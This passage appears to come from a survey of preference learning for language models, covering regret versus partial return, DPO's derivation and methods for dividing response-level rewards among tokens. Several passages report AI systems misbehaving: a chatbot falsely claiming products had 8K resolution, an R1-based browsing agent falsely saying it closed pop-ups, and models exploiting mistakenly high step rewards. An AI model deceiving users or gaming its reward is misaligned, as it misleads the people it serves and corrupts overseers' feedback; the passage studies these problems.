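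They compared SP3O with three other methods that don't use a reward model, including a version of Direct Preference Optimization that collects new comparisons during training. On all three robot tasks, SP3O had the best result for the longest runs with at least one of the three segment lengths they tried. As in their test of clip lengths, the rater was a program that took its forecast from the rest of the recording. The methods were therefore matched on the amount of video shown, but not on the information used for each answer. The experiment also can't show whether dropping the reward model helped, because it didn't include a method that learns one.

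In a second experiment, Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, and the other methods compared whole continuations. SP3O did better than the version of Direct Preference Optimization tested and about as well as P3O, the method it extends. With longer continuations, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps than the other methods. The labels came from a program that rated each sentence's toxicity without regard to what might follow, so they did not match SP3O's preference model.

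## What a comparison of two language-model responses can reveal

The van in the delivery game moves one square at a time, but text doesn't divide into actions as obviously. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as an action before a preference model can score a response.

### Whole responses or single tokens

In one formulation, the whole response is a single action. The state is the prompt, meaning the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and the language model picks a response from all possible texts. Researchers call a task that ends after one action a contextual bandit.

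In the other formulation, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A special marker ends the response and leads to a terminal state.

Standard training treats a response both as a single action and as a sequence of token choices. It first fits a reward function that scores whole responses, then trains the language model token by token, usually with PPO. The model receives the learned score only at the last token, but at every token it also receives a small penalty for departing from a reference model, typically its own earlier version. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out the contradiction in learning a reward for one large action and then optimizing hundreds of small ones.

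### Complete answers to one prompt

Regret and partial return make the same predictions when the two responses being compared are complete answers to one prompt. This is because, in the token formulation, both answers start from the prompt and end in a terminal state, and transitions are deterministic: adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result.

Bootstrapped return and the change in expected return also agree if the rater thinks nothing follows the answer. More comparisons of this kind can't show which statistic raters use, and a reward function that predicts their choices well isn't evidence that they use partial return.

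The models come apart when one of the conditions fails:

- **Unfinished answers.** Two half-written solutions to a math problem both have a partial return of 0 if the only reward is for a correct final result. A rater will still prefer the one that is on track to the one that has just divided by zero. Regret may not explain this either, because an optimal writer could notice the mistake and correct it at little cost. The rater may instead expect this particular language model to carry on with the error.
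- **Different prompts.** Suppose one answer collects a total reward of 3 where 5 was possible, and an answer to a harder question collects 2 where 2 was the most possible. Partial return gives the first a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Regret gives the second 0.88, because it contains no mistake.
- **Conversations.** Nobody knows in advance how a user will reply, so chance enters. Two assistants may ask the same sensible question, and one user answers it while the other leaves. The assistants have the same regret, but the first conversation probably has the higher partial return.

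For two conversations that start with the same prompt and have both ended, luck in the users' replies is the only thing that separates the two statistics. Without discounting, the sum of rewards in such a conversation is

$$\Sigma_\sigma r = V^*(s_0) - \text{regret}(\sigma) + \text{luck}(\sigma),$$

where the last term adds up how much better or worse each reply turned out than expected.

### Later turns and the discount factor

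Chat assistants hold conversations of many turns, but raters usually compare only two candidates for the next response. According to Knox and colleagues, standard training uses these labels to learn a score for one turn, then has the language model maximize that score at every turn, as if the conversation ended there. This amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. They call this choice unexplained, since an agent normally accumulates reward over the whole task. The labels can't justify it, because if people judge by partial return, comparisons of single steps look the same under every discount factor.

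The choice matters when the reward for a good response comes later. Suppose a user asks a question about football, and half of all users mean the American game. Guessing satisfies the user half of the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and ends the conversation. Asking which game she means gives a reward of -0.1 for the delay and leads to a correct answer worth 1 on the next turn.

| | Guess | Ask |
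|---|---|---|
| Reward for this turn | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Value with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Advantage with $\gamma = 0.9$ | −0.3 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes the true reward with $\gamma = 0$ never asks a question. But if raters judge by regret, the learned score estimates the advantage, and the question scores highest. The designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor, because the raters have already taken later turns into account. Knox and colleagues stress that the program stays exactly the same. Even the token-by-token stage can remain, with the advantage of the whole response assigned at the last token.

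Under this interpretation, ignoring later turns may even protect the assistant from errors in the scores. Raters always compare responses to the same conversation so far, so the scores can be off by a different amount in each conversation. An assistant that added up scores over many turns could raise its total by steering users toward conversations where that amount is large.

Some designers may still want a reward function whose outputs they can add up over many turns, for example so that an assistant can learn from long-term outcomes. Knox and colleagues suggest fitting the regret model for this purpose, but it requires optimal advantages, which are hard to approximate for a large language model.

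### What raters would have to foresee

If we interpret the score as an advantage, the rater, rather than the designer, has to account for later turns by considering how users might reply and how well the assistant could respond. The delivery game suggests that people look ahead in a small grid, but a conversation is much harder to predict.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters often fail to imagine how a conversation would continue. They argue that someone who sees only the conversation so far will struggle to judge how useful a clarifying question is, and may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. They propose "double-turn" comparisons, in which the rater answers the question, sees the assistant's next response, and only then chooses. The segment she judges then includes part of the future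 she would otherwise have had to imagine.

They tested the idea on factual questions, many of them ambiguous, with a program in place of the raters. They first trained three small language models by imitation to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further to favor some questions over others. One version of this further training ranked the questions with a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Another ranked them by whether the assistant gave the expected answer after the simulated user replied. The table shows F1 scores, which reach 100 if the assistant gives all the expected answers and no others.

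| How the questions were ranked | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Answer after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking at the next turn clearly helped, while the single-turn scores barely helped two of the three models. But the double-turn labels were also based on the known correct answers, which the reward model didn't have. Both versions compared questions only with other questions, so these results don't test whether raters prefer a presumptuous answer to a question. No people labeled the responses, so the suspicion about raters is still a plausible guess.

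There is evidence that people misjudge what a response will lead to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 participants shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

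Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model supplied both kinds of feedback.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regretted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

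True utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. People's first ratings of the chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot had served them much worse. In an example from the study, that chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

An accurate advantage would have reflected the bad purchases, so these first ratings were poor estimates of it. Bootstrapped return, which allows for a rater's false beliefs, wouldn't solve the problem either. Marklund and Van Roy's proof requires the rater to hold the same beliefs about the environment whichever clip she has seen, but here the chatbot's claims changed what people believed. Liang and colleagues instead have a program simulate the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting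 them.

The experiment was a hard test of foresight, because participants had no way to check what the chatbot told them. Each participant also rated a single conversation instead of comparing two. A rater who saw the two chatbots contradict each other might have become suspicious.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first learning a separate reward function. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of a high reward $r(x,y)$ for the response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The derivation has four steps:

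1. The best policy for this goal multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:
$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$
The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response.
2. Solving for the reward gives
$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$
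3. The logistic rule uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels.
4. The language model in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of $\pi_r$. If the rater chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss is
$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}, \qquad D = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

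Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the language model still ranks the pair wrongly. The third step depends on the shared prompt, because the unknown $Z$ terms would remain in the formula if the responses answered different prompts. The shared prompt therefore makes DPO possible, but it also helps to hide whether raters judge by partial return or regret.

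This derivation treats the whole response as one action. Contrastive Preference Learning makes a similar substitution for segments of many steps, and its basic form uses no reference model.

### What the score of one token stands for

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the DPO loss splits into a sum with one term per token. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues worked out what each term means for the best policy:

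$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The values $V^*$ include future penalties for departing from the reference model. A token's score is therefore its advantage, or how much the token improved the response's prospects, counting any reward for the token itself. Over a complete response, the scores add up to the sum of its rewards minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared, and the DPO loss follows again.

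Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. The reference model writes "Yes" or "No" with equal probability and then closes the response. The correct answer is "No", since 91 is 7 times 13, and it earns a reward of 2 when the response closes. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes "No" 88 percent of the time, and the scores are as follows:

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Score |
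|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0 | 1.43 | 2 | 0.57 |
| End of the response after "No" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| End of the response after "Yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "No" gets all the credit, although the reward comes later. If the reward of 2 came from the word itself, the four scores would not change. The scores show where the prospects changed, so we can't tell from them whether a rater valued a phrase for its own sake or for what it led to.

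A token can have a negative score even if raters didn't dislike it. The scores in the example average −0.43 over what the reference model would write, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this average is always negative once the policy differs from the reference model. They use this to explain why DPO often makes even the chosen responses less probable. That should happen on average if the reference model has already learned to imitate those responses.

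The formula describes the best policy, but a label for a whole response constrains only the difference between two sums over tokens. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response keeps its probability. The language model can then predict the rater's choice with a probability of 0.88 by making each of 200 tokens in the chosen response about 10.5 percent more probable, or by making about nine tokens ten times as probable and leaving the rest alone. Both changes give almost the same loss, but they divide the credit among the tokens differently.

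If raters followed the logistic rule and made unlimited comparisons among all possible answers to a prompt, their choices would determine the best policy's probability for every answer, and therefore for every token. Real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, so the division of credit among tokens depends largely on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

In an encouraging example, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a person had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary to falsely mention an offer of 250,000 and a management position. The model's scores for individual tokens changed mainly at the two errors, though the training labels had covered only whole summaries. The researchers call this evidence qualitative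 and ask for larger studies. Errors planted in an otherwise good summary are also easier to locate than a weak argument spread over several paragraphs.

### People who compare conversations and agent runs

Comparisons of whole conversations could show more about what people judge, but common datasets contain few of them. *MUSIC* (2025) reports that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or conversations that differ only in the final turn. *Amulet* (2025), which studies how well language models judge long conversations, likewise uses data in which people chose between two final responses to the same conversation, so each comparison covers only one turn, however long the conversation is.

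Some projects do collect judgments of whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025) contains human annotations of both single turns and entire conversations, on nine dimensions set by its guidelines. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), ten people compared a specially trained assistant with GPT-4o on 77 dialogues, using four criteria that included qualities such as engagement and flow. They preferred the trained assistant more than 70 percent of the time. A language model that judged the full test set preferred it only about 40 percent of the time and declared many ties. The people apparently noticed differences that the model missed, but they knew from the criteria what to look for.

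When people compare two agent runs, in which a language model carries out a task through many actions, they may judge the result or the actions that led to it. In some studies, the design determines which they judge. In *GAMEGO* (2026), six experts compared video games written by AI agents and played each game to the end before choosing. They judged the finished games, so a wasteful run was not penalized if it produced a good game. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people compared the runs themselves to check labels from language models. They agreed closely on 51 cases about refusing unsafe requests, but both followed a written rubric.

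Judging only success also discards much of what happened. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found that about 75 percent of comparisons end in a tie when a program checks only whether agents succeeded. Ties fall to about 35 percent when the measure also includes when the agents made progress.

In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), participants submitted tasks for two web-browsing agents, then saw each agent's output along with a written trace of its steps and an animation of the browser. They marked the steps that had gone wrong and voted for the agent that had done the task better. The study kept 109 responses from 98 people.

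New participants later judged 25 of these tasks, taking 57 seconds per choice on average. Their majority vote matched the original participant's choice on 63.2 percent of the tasks, and on every remaining task once the researchers excluded ties. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people mostly agree on which run is better but differ in how large the gap must be before they stop calling it a tie. A preference model that consists only of a statistic and a logistic rule cannot represent these personal thresholds.

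The votes may have depended heavily on what the agents wrote. GPT-4o matched 79 percent of the original votes when it saw only the written traces, but 48 percent when it saw only the animations. The gap could also mean that GPT-4o is bad at interpreting animations. The agent with the highest rating used DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five language models that couldn't see images. In separate tests, R1 consistently misled users by saying it had closed pop-up banners it couldn't see. The agent's lead may be luck, since there were only 109 votes, but people who judge a run by the agent's own account of it would reward such false claims.

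## Methods that divide a response-level preference among tokens

Suppose a user asks what a 40-dollar jacket costs after a 25 percent discount and a 10 percent tax on the sale price. Two answers both start by giving a discount of 10 dollars and a sale price of 30. Answer A then gives a tax of 3 dollars and a total of 33. Answer B takes 10 percent of the original price instead, so it gives a tax of 4 dollars and a total of 34. The rater chooses A.

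Her label covers the whole answer, so a program that uses it to train a language model has to decide which tokens deserve the credit. Suppose the program has learned a score of +1 for A and −1 for B. Each row below divides these scores among the four steps, with the share in A before the slash and the share in B after it:

| Division | Discount | Sale price | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
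| All on the total | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 |
| Even | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 |

Every row gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88, so the label can't be used to choose between them. Assigning the whole penalty to the tax step penalizes B where it went wrong. Assigning it all to the total may be closer to what the rater judged, if she checked only the final number. Dividing it evenly also penalizes B for two correct steps.

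Standard training gives the whole score to the last token, which avoids having to decide how to divide it. Researchers divide it for two reasons. Rewards on earlier tokens may speed up training, because the algorithm no longer has to work out from a single number which of several hundred tokens mattered. They may also show which parts of a response the rater valued. Faster training does not show that the rewards match what the rater valued, however, because a reward can help an algorithm learn even if it falls on tokens she never noticed.

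### Dividing a reward model's score by attention

An ordinary reward model gives a finished response one score, $r_C$. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the fact that such a model is a transformer, which gives each token an attention weight when it computes the score. They take the weights from the last layer, average them over its parallel attention heads, and rescale them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ of the response's tokens add up to 1. The reward for token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens is then

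$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} b\,\alpha_t\, r_C & \text{if } t < T,\\ b\,\alpha_t\, r_C + (1-b)\, r_C & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

The number $b$ sets how much of the score the method spreads across tokens. At $b = 0$, the method is the same as standard training. At $b = 1$, a score of 2 with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 becomes token rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.2. PPO then trains the language model on these rewards. The method adds almost no computation, because the reward model has already calculated the weights.

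Chan and colleagues compared it with standard training and with an even division of the score. The table shows the average reward during training:

| Task | Whole score on the last token | Even division | Division by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, the attention method matched the highest reward of standard training in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the method's responses to those of standard training 69 percent of the time. The language models, which included GPT-2, are small and old by current standards.

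Dividing the score evenly uses no information about which tokens mattered, yet in dialogue it produced about 86 percent of the improvement. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, standard training often collapsed, while training stayed stable when the score was divided either evenly or by attention. Much of the benefit in these cases therefore comes from having some reward at every token. But in the main film-review test, even division did worse than standard training and division by attention did better, so the attention weights helped there.

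The weights are a poor guide to what was good or bad in a response, because they are never negative. As in the method that Verma and Metcalf used for robots, every share has the same sign as the total, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts get the same treatment. Suppose a summary scores 2 and contains one false figure, to which the reward model gives a weight of 0.6. That figure then earns 1.2, the largest reward in the summary. Even the sign is partly arbitrary, since comparing answers to the same prompt determines only the difference between their scores. Adding 2 to both scores in the jacket example would give B's wrong tax a positive reward.

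Other methods measure a token's contribution more directly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, and estimates how a step's score would change if each token in turn were replaced with an empty one. A first-order approximation gives all the estimates at once. Training with these rewards matched the best accuracy of outcome-only training in a quarter to a third as many training steps. These estimates, unlike attention weights, can be negative, but the paper leaves fuller use of the sign to future work. It also notes that the method depends on the quality of the process reward model. *ARCA* (2026) mentions two further methods, *RED* (2024) and SCAR. *RED* redistributes a reward model's score over the response and consistently improved on undivided scores in its tests. SCAR uses the Shapley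 value from game theory, which averages a player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join a team.

### When the division leaves the best policy unchanged

Chan and colleagues argue that a policy optimal for the divided reward is also optimal for the original score. They rely on the reward-shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which requires a bonus function that depends only on the current state. But their function for an unfinished response is the score of the finished response multiplied by the total attention weight on the tokens written so far. Both factors depend on tokens the language model has not yet written.

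The conclusion holds for a simpler reason. The shares add up to 1, so each finished response still earns a total of $r_C$. Without discounting, each policy therefore has the same expected total whether the program divides the score by attention, evenly, or at random. The best policy stays the best, but this doesn't show that the credit went to the right tokens.

Discounting removes the guarantee. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 on the first of 200 tokens is worth 1 at the start of the response, while the same reward on the last token is worth 0.14. A language model could then increase its return by writing responses whose credit falls on early tokens. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy, which training rarely reaches, and the division can affect which policy training produces.

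*S2T-RLHF* (2026) preserves the total in two stages. It first divides the score among sentences, then each sentence's share among its tokens, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A small network learns the token weights from the progress of training, without token labels. In practice, though, the program uses the weights to scale PPO's advantage estimates and limits the result for stability, so the total is no longer guaranteed to be preserved exactly.

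### Log-probability ratios as token rewards

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, proposed Reinforced Token Optimization, which gets its token rewards from a language model that DPO has already trained on the comparisons. For each token, the reward is

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO then trains a language model using these log-ratios as token rewards. Zhong and colleagues assume that a rater adds up the tokens' rewards, which is partial return with each token as a step. For the best policy, however, the log-ratios are advantages. Their sums still rank complete answers to the same prompt correctly.

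In the original tests, the method beat PPO with a single score per response by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. It appeared to train more efficiently, since it reached PPO's level with one eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO had stopped improving.

For math problems, a program can check the final answer, so researchers often replace the comparison with a label for each solution, correct or incorrect. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model on such labels and then uses its log-ratios to score the steps. With the cross-entropy loss, the predicted probability that a solution is correct is

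$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_t \hat r_t}}.$$

The resulting scores outperformed a method that labels steps automatically by tree search, with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding automatic step labels brought no further improvement. The labels for finished solutions may already have contained the useful information in the step labels, or the step labels may have been too inaccurate to help.

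PRIME, a 2025 method, updates such a reward model while the language model trains. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it combines the token rewards with the outcome and compares each solution with other solutions to the same problem. The survey also describes how a language model can exploit steps whose rewards are mistakenly high when the step rewards are added up. A method called PURE therefore uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum. If four steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, adding a fifth step worth 0.6 raises the sum from 2.5 to 3.1, but the lowest reward stays at 0.1, so the model gains nothing from the extra step.

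Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that log-ratios make unreliable token rewards because training constrains only their sum. Many divisions fit the same labels, as in the jacket example, and the program may give credit to formatting that happens to accompany correct answers. Their alternative trains a score for every prefix, meaning the solution up to token $t$:

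$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model. The loss pushes this score above a positive margin for every prefix of a correct solution and below the corresponding negative margin for every prefix of an incorrect one. In the jacket example, the two shared steps lead to a correct total in A and a wrong one in B, so their score should be near the middle. A prefix that ends with the wrong tax leads mostly to wrong totals and gets a low score. A token's credit is the change it makes to the sum before division by $t$, so the wrong tax should get most of the blame.

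Gao and colleagues trained four language models with several kinds of token credit. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of math problems. Every method in the table also uses the outcome of each solution.

| Token credit | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| DPO log-ratios | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
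| Prefix scores | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

PRIME and DPO log-ratios each helped two of the four models and hurt the other two, so dense credit does not always improve training. Prefix scores helped all four, though by only 0.1 points on the largest Llama model.

Even an accurate prefix score measures how often this particular language model reaches a correct answer from that point, not what a rater thinks of the step. If the model usually rechecks its arithmetic, the wrong tax lowers the score only slightly, although a rater may consider it a serious mistake.

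### Scoring phrases

A single token may be only a fragment of a word, and its contribution often depends on the tokens after it. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores short phrases. The method divides a response by measuring how uncertain a language model is about each next token. The next token is usually easy to predict in the middle of a phrase, so a new phrase starts where uncertainty is high. The cutoff is an entropy of 1.75, which in natural logarithms corresponds to choosing among about six equally likely tokens.

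The reward model gives each phrase a score, and the average of the scores goes into the usual logistic rule. For a response with $K$ phrases,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat r_k.$$

The model learns from ordinary comparisons of whole responses. During PPO training, the program normalizes each phrase's score and divides it evenly among the phrase's tokens.

The next table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to that of a fixed reference model on AlpacaEval 2, in percent and corrected for length:

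| Unit that receives a reward | Phi-3 mini | Phi-3.1 mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 | 19.39 | 21.20 |
| Token | 27.82 | 22.48 | 23.84 |
| Phrase | 31.05 | 26.19 | 25.11 |

Yin and colleagues also tried rewarding each sentence on Phi-3 mini, which gave 25.56, less than a single reward for the whole response. When they averaged the phrase scores into a single reward at the end of the response, the result was 27.15, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. So the phrase model was apparently no better at judging whole responses, and the gain came from placing rewards along the way. The main comparison has no version that divides an ordinary score evenly, so we can't tell from it how much of this gain depends on which phrases got the credit.

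Averaging the phrase rewards is an assumption about how people judge responses. Yin and colleagues chose it after looking at examples in which the preferred response contained key phrases that answered the question, and they say that other datasets may need a different formula. The language model, however, is trained to maximize the sum of the phrase rewards. Suppose one response has three phrases worth 2 each and another has five worth 1.5 each. The average favors the shorter response, 2 to 1.5, while the sum favors the longer one, 7.5 to 6. Dividing credit this way can therefore change which policy is best.

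The normalization affects this conflict because it subtracts an amount from every phrase's reward. The undetermined constant in clips of different lengths causes a similar problem. Yin and colleagues subtract the typical reward for the phrase's position in the response and divide by the typical spread there. Phi-3 mini's result fell from 31.05 to 17.34 when they used the mean and spread of all phrase rewards instead, and to 19.64 when they used no normalization. These changes also affected the scale of the rewards, so the subtraction may not explain the whole drop.

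For conversations, *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) assigns credit to whole turns rather than to single tokens, because token-level log-ratios are noisy and often generalize poorly.

### Labels from people on parts of a response

The ambiguity shrinks if people mark which parts are good and bad. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses such labels to train coding agents. Annotators evaluate an agent's behavior step by step, and their feedback is used to label each token positive, neutral or negative. Ordinary imitation would train the agent to copy all the tokens equally. Giving negative tokens less weight makes the agent copy them less, but doesn't train it to avoid them.

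The paper therefore adapts KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labeled good or bad, to stretches of text with the same label. The score of a stretch $S_k$ is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

$$r(S_k) = \sum_{t \in S_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Training raises this score for positive stretches and lowers it for negative ones. Each stretch contains everything the agent wrote in answer to one user request, which can be a lot of text. The labels show which requests the agent handled well, but they still don't determine how to divide credit among the tokens within a stretch.

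Finer labels require more detailed guidelines. In answer B, for example, the total of 34 follows correctly from the wrong tax, so the guidelines must specify whether annotators should mark it as an error. Yin and colleagues add that people can easily compare whole summaries or replies, but there is often no clear standard for judging a single part of one.

### Token scores and the rater's reasons

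Token scores should at least not depend heavily on wording that raters don't care about. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that log-ratios do. They compared log-ratios with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds were trained from the same language models on the same comparisons.

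In a simple test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Ordinary reward models and the log-ratios both ranked the original responses perfectly. After the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratios reversed the order of most pairs and ranked only about 2 percent correctly.

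The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so if training makes "Yes" more probable at the start of a response, other openings such as "Absolutely" can become less probable, even though the rater would like them just as much. An ordinary reward model can give both openings a high score if it represents them similarly.

With realistic training data from chats, the difference was smaller. The table shows how often each score ranked a pair correctly, in percent, averaged over six language models:

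| Test responses | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

Log-ratios did worse on some tasks but better on math and code. Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that they do worse because the same network must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. In a graph puzzle, log-ratios identified correct solutions 99 percent of the time, although the language model could not produce any.

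All these tests ranked whole responses, so they don't show how credit is divided among the tokens within a response. But methods such as Reinforced Token Optimization use the same log-ratios to reward individual tokens. If a correct step can lose credit because of its wording, low scores on its tokens are weak evidence that the rater disliked the step.

Gao and colleagues tested the division itself with ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which human experts have marked where the reasoning first goes wrong. They also measured how well each score picked a correct solution from 4, 16 or 64 candidates. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions and the F1 score for finding errors, both out of 100:

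| Score | Choosing a solution, Qwen3 0.6B | Finding errors, Qwen3 0.6B | Choosing a solution, Qwen3 8B | Finding errors, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO log-ratios | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Log-ratios from correctness labels | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Prefix scores | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

With the larger model, all three scores worked equally well for choosing solutions, but prefix scores were somewhat better for finding errors. With the smaller model, prefix scores were much better for finding errors and only slightly better for choosing solutions. A score can therefore rank whole solutions well and still misidentify which steps are wrong. Part of the gap may come from layout, since ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from those used in training.

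The two abilities also benefit from different training. Giving later prefixes more weight made the smaller model better at choosing solutions, while giving earlier prefixes more weight made it better at finding errors. The reward model that best predicts preferences between whole responses may therefore not have the most accurate token scores.

These marks show which steps are wrong, but a rater may prefer a response for other reasons, such as its tone or brevity, and no expert can mark the correct location of those. For ordinary text, researchers have mostly inspected examples. Yin and colleagues show that their phrase scores are high for key phrases and low for repeated sentences, while a token-level model sometimes rewards only a few letters of a word. *Se-DPO* (2026), which learns how much credit each token should get during DPO training, reports that variable names get more credit than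 comment markers in code, and that characters' names get more credit in stories. These patterns are plausible, but a reader who looks for sensible highlights will probably find some.

Few studies appear to compare these token-level scores with what the raters noticed. The BrowserArena study has both votes and marked steps from the same people, but too few to train a reward model. With more such data, researchers could check whether a reward model trained on votes gives its lowest scores to the marked steps.
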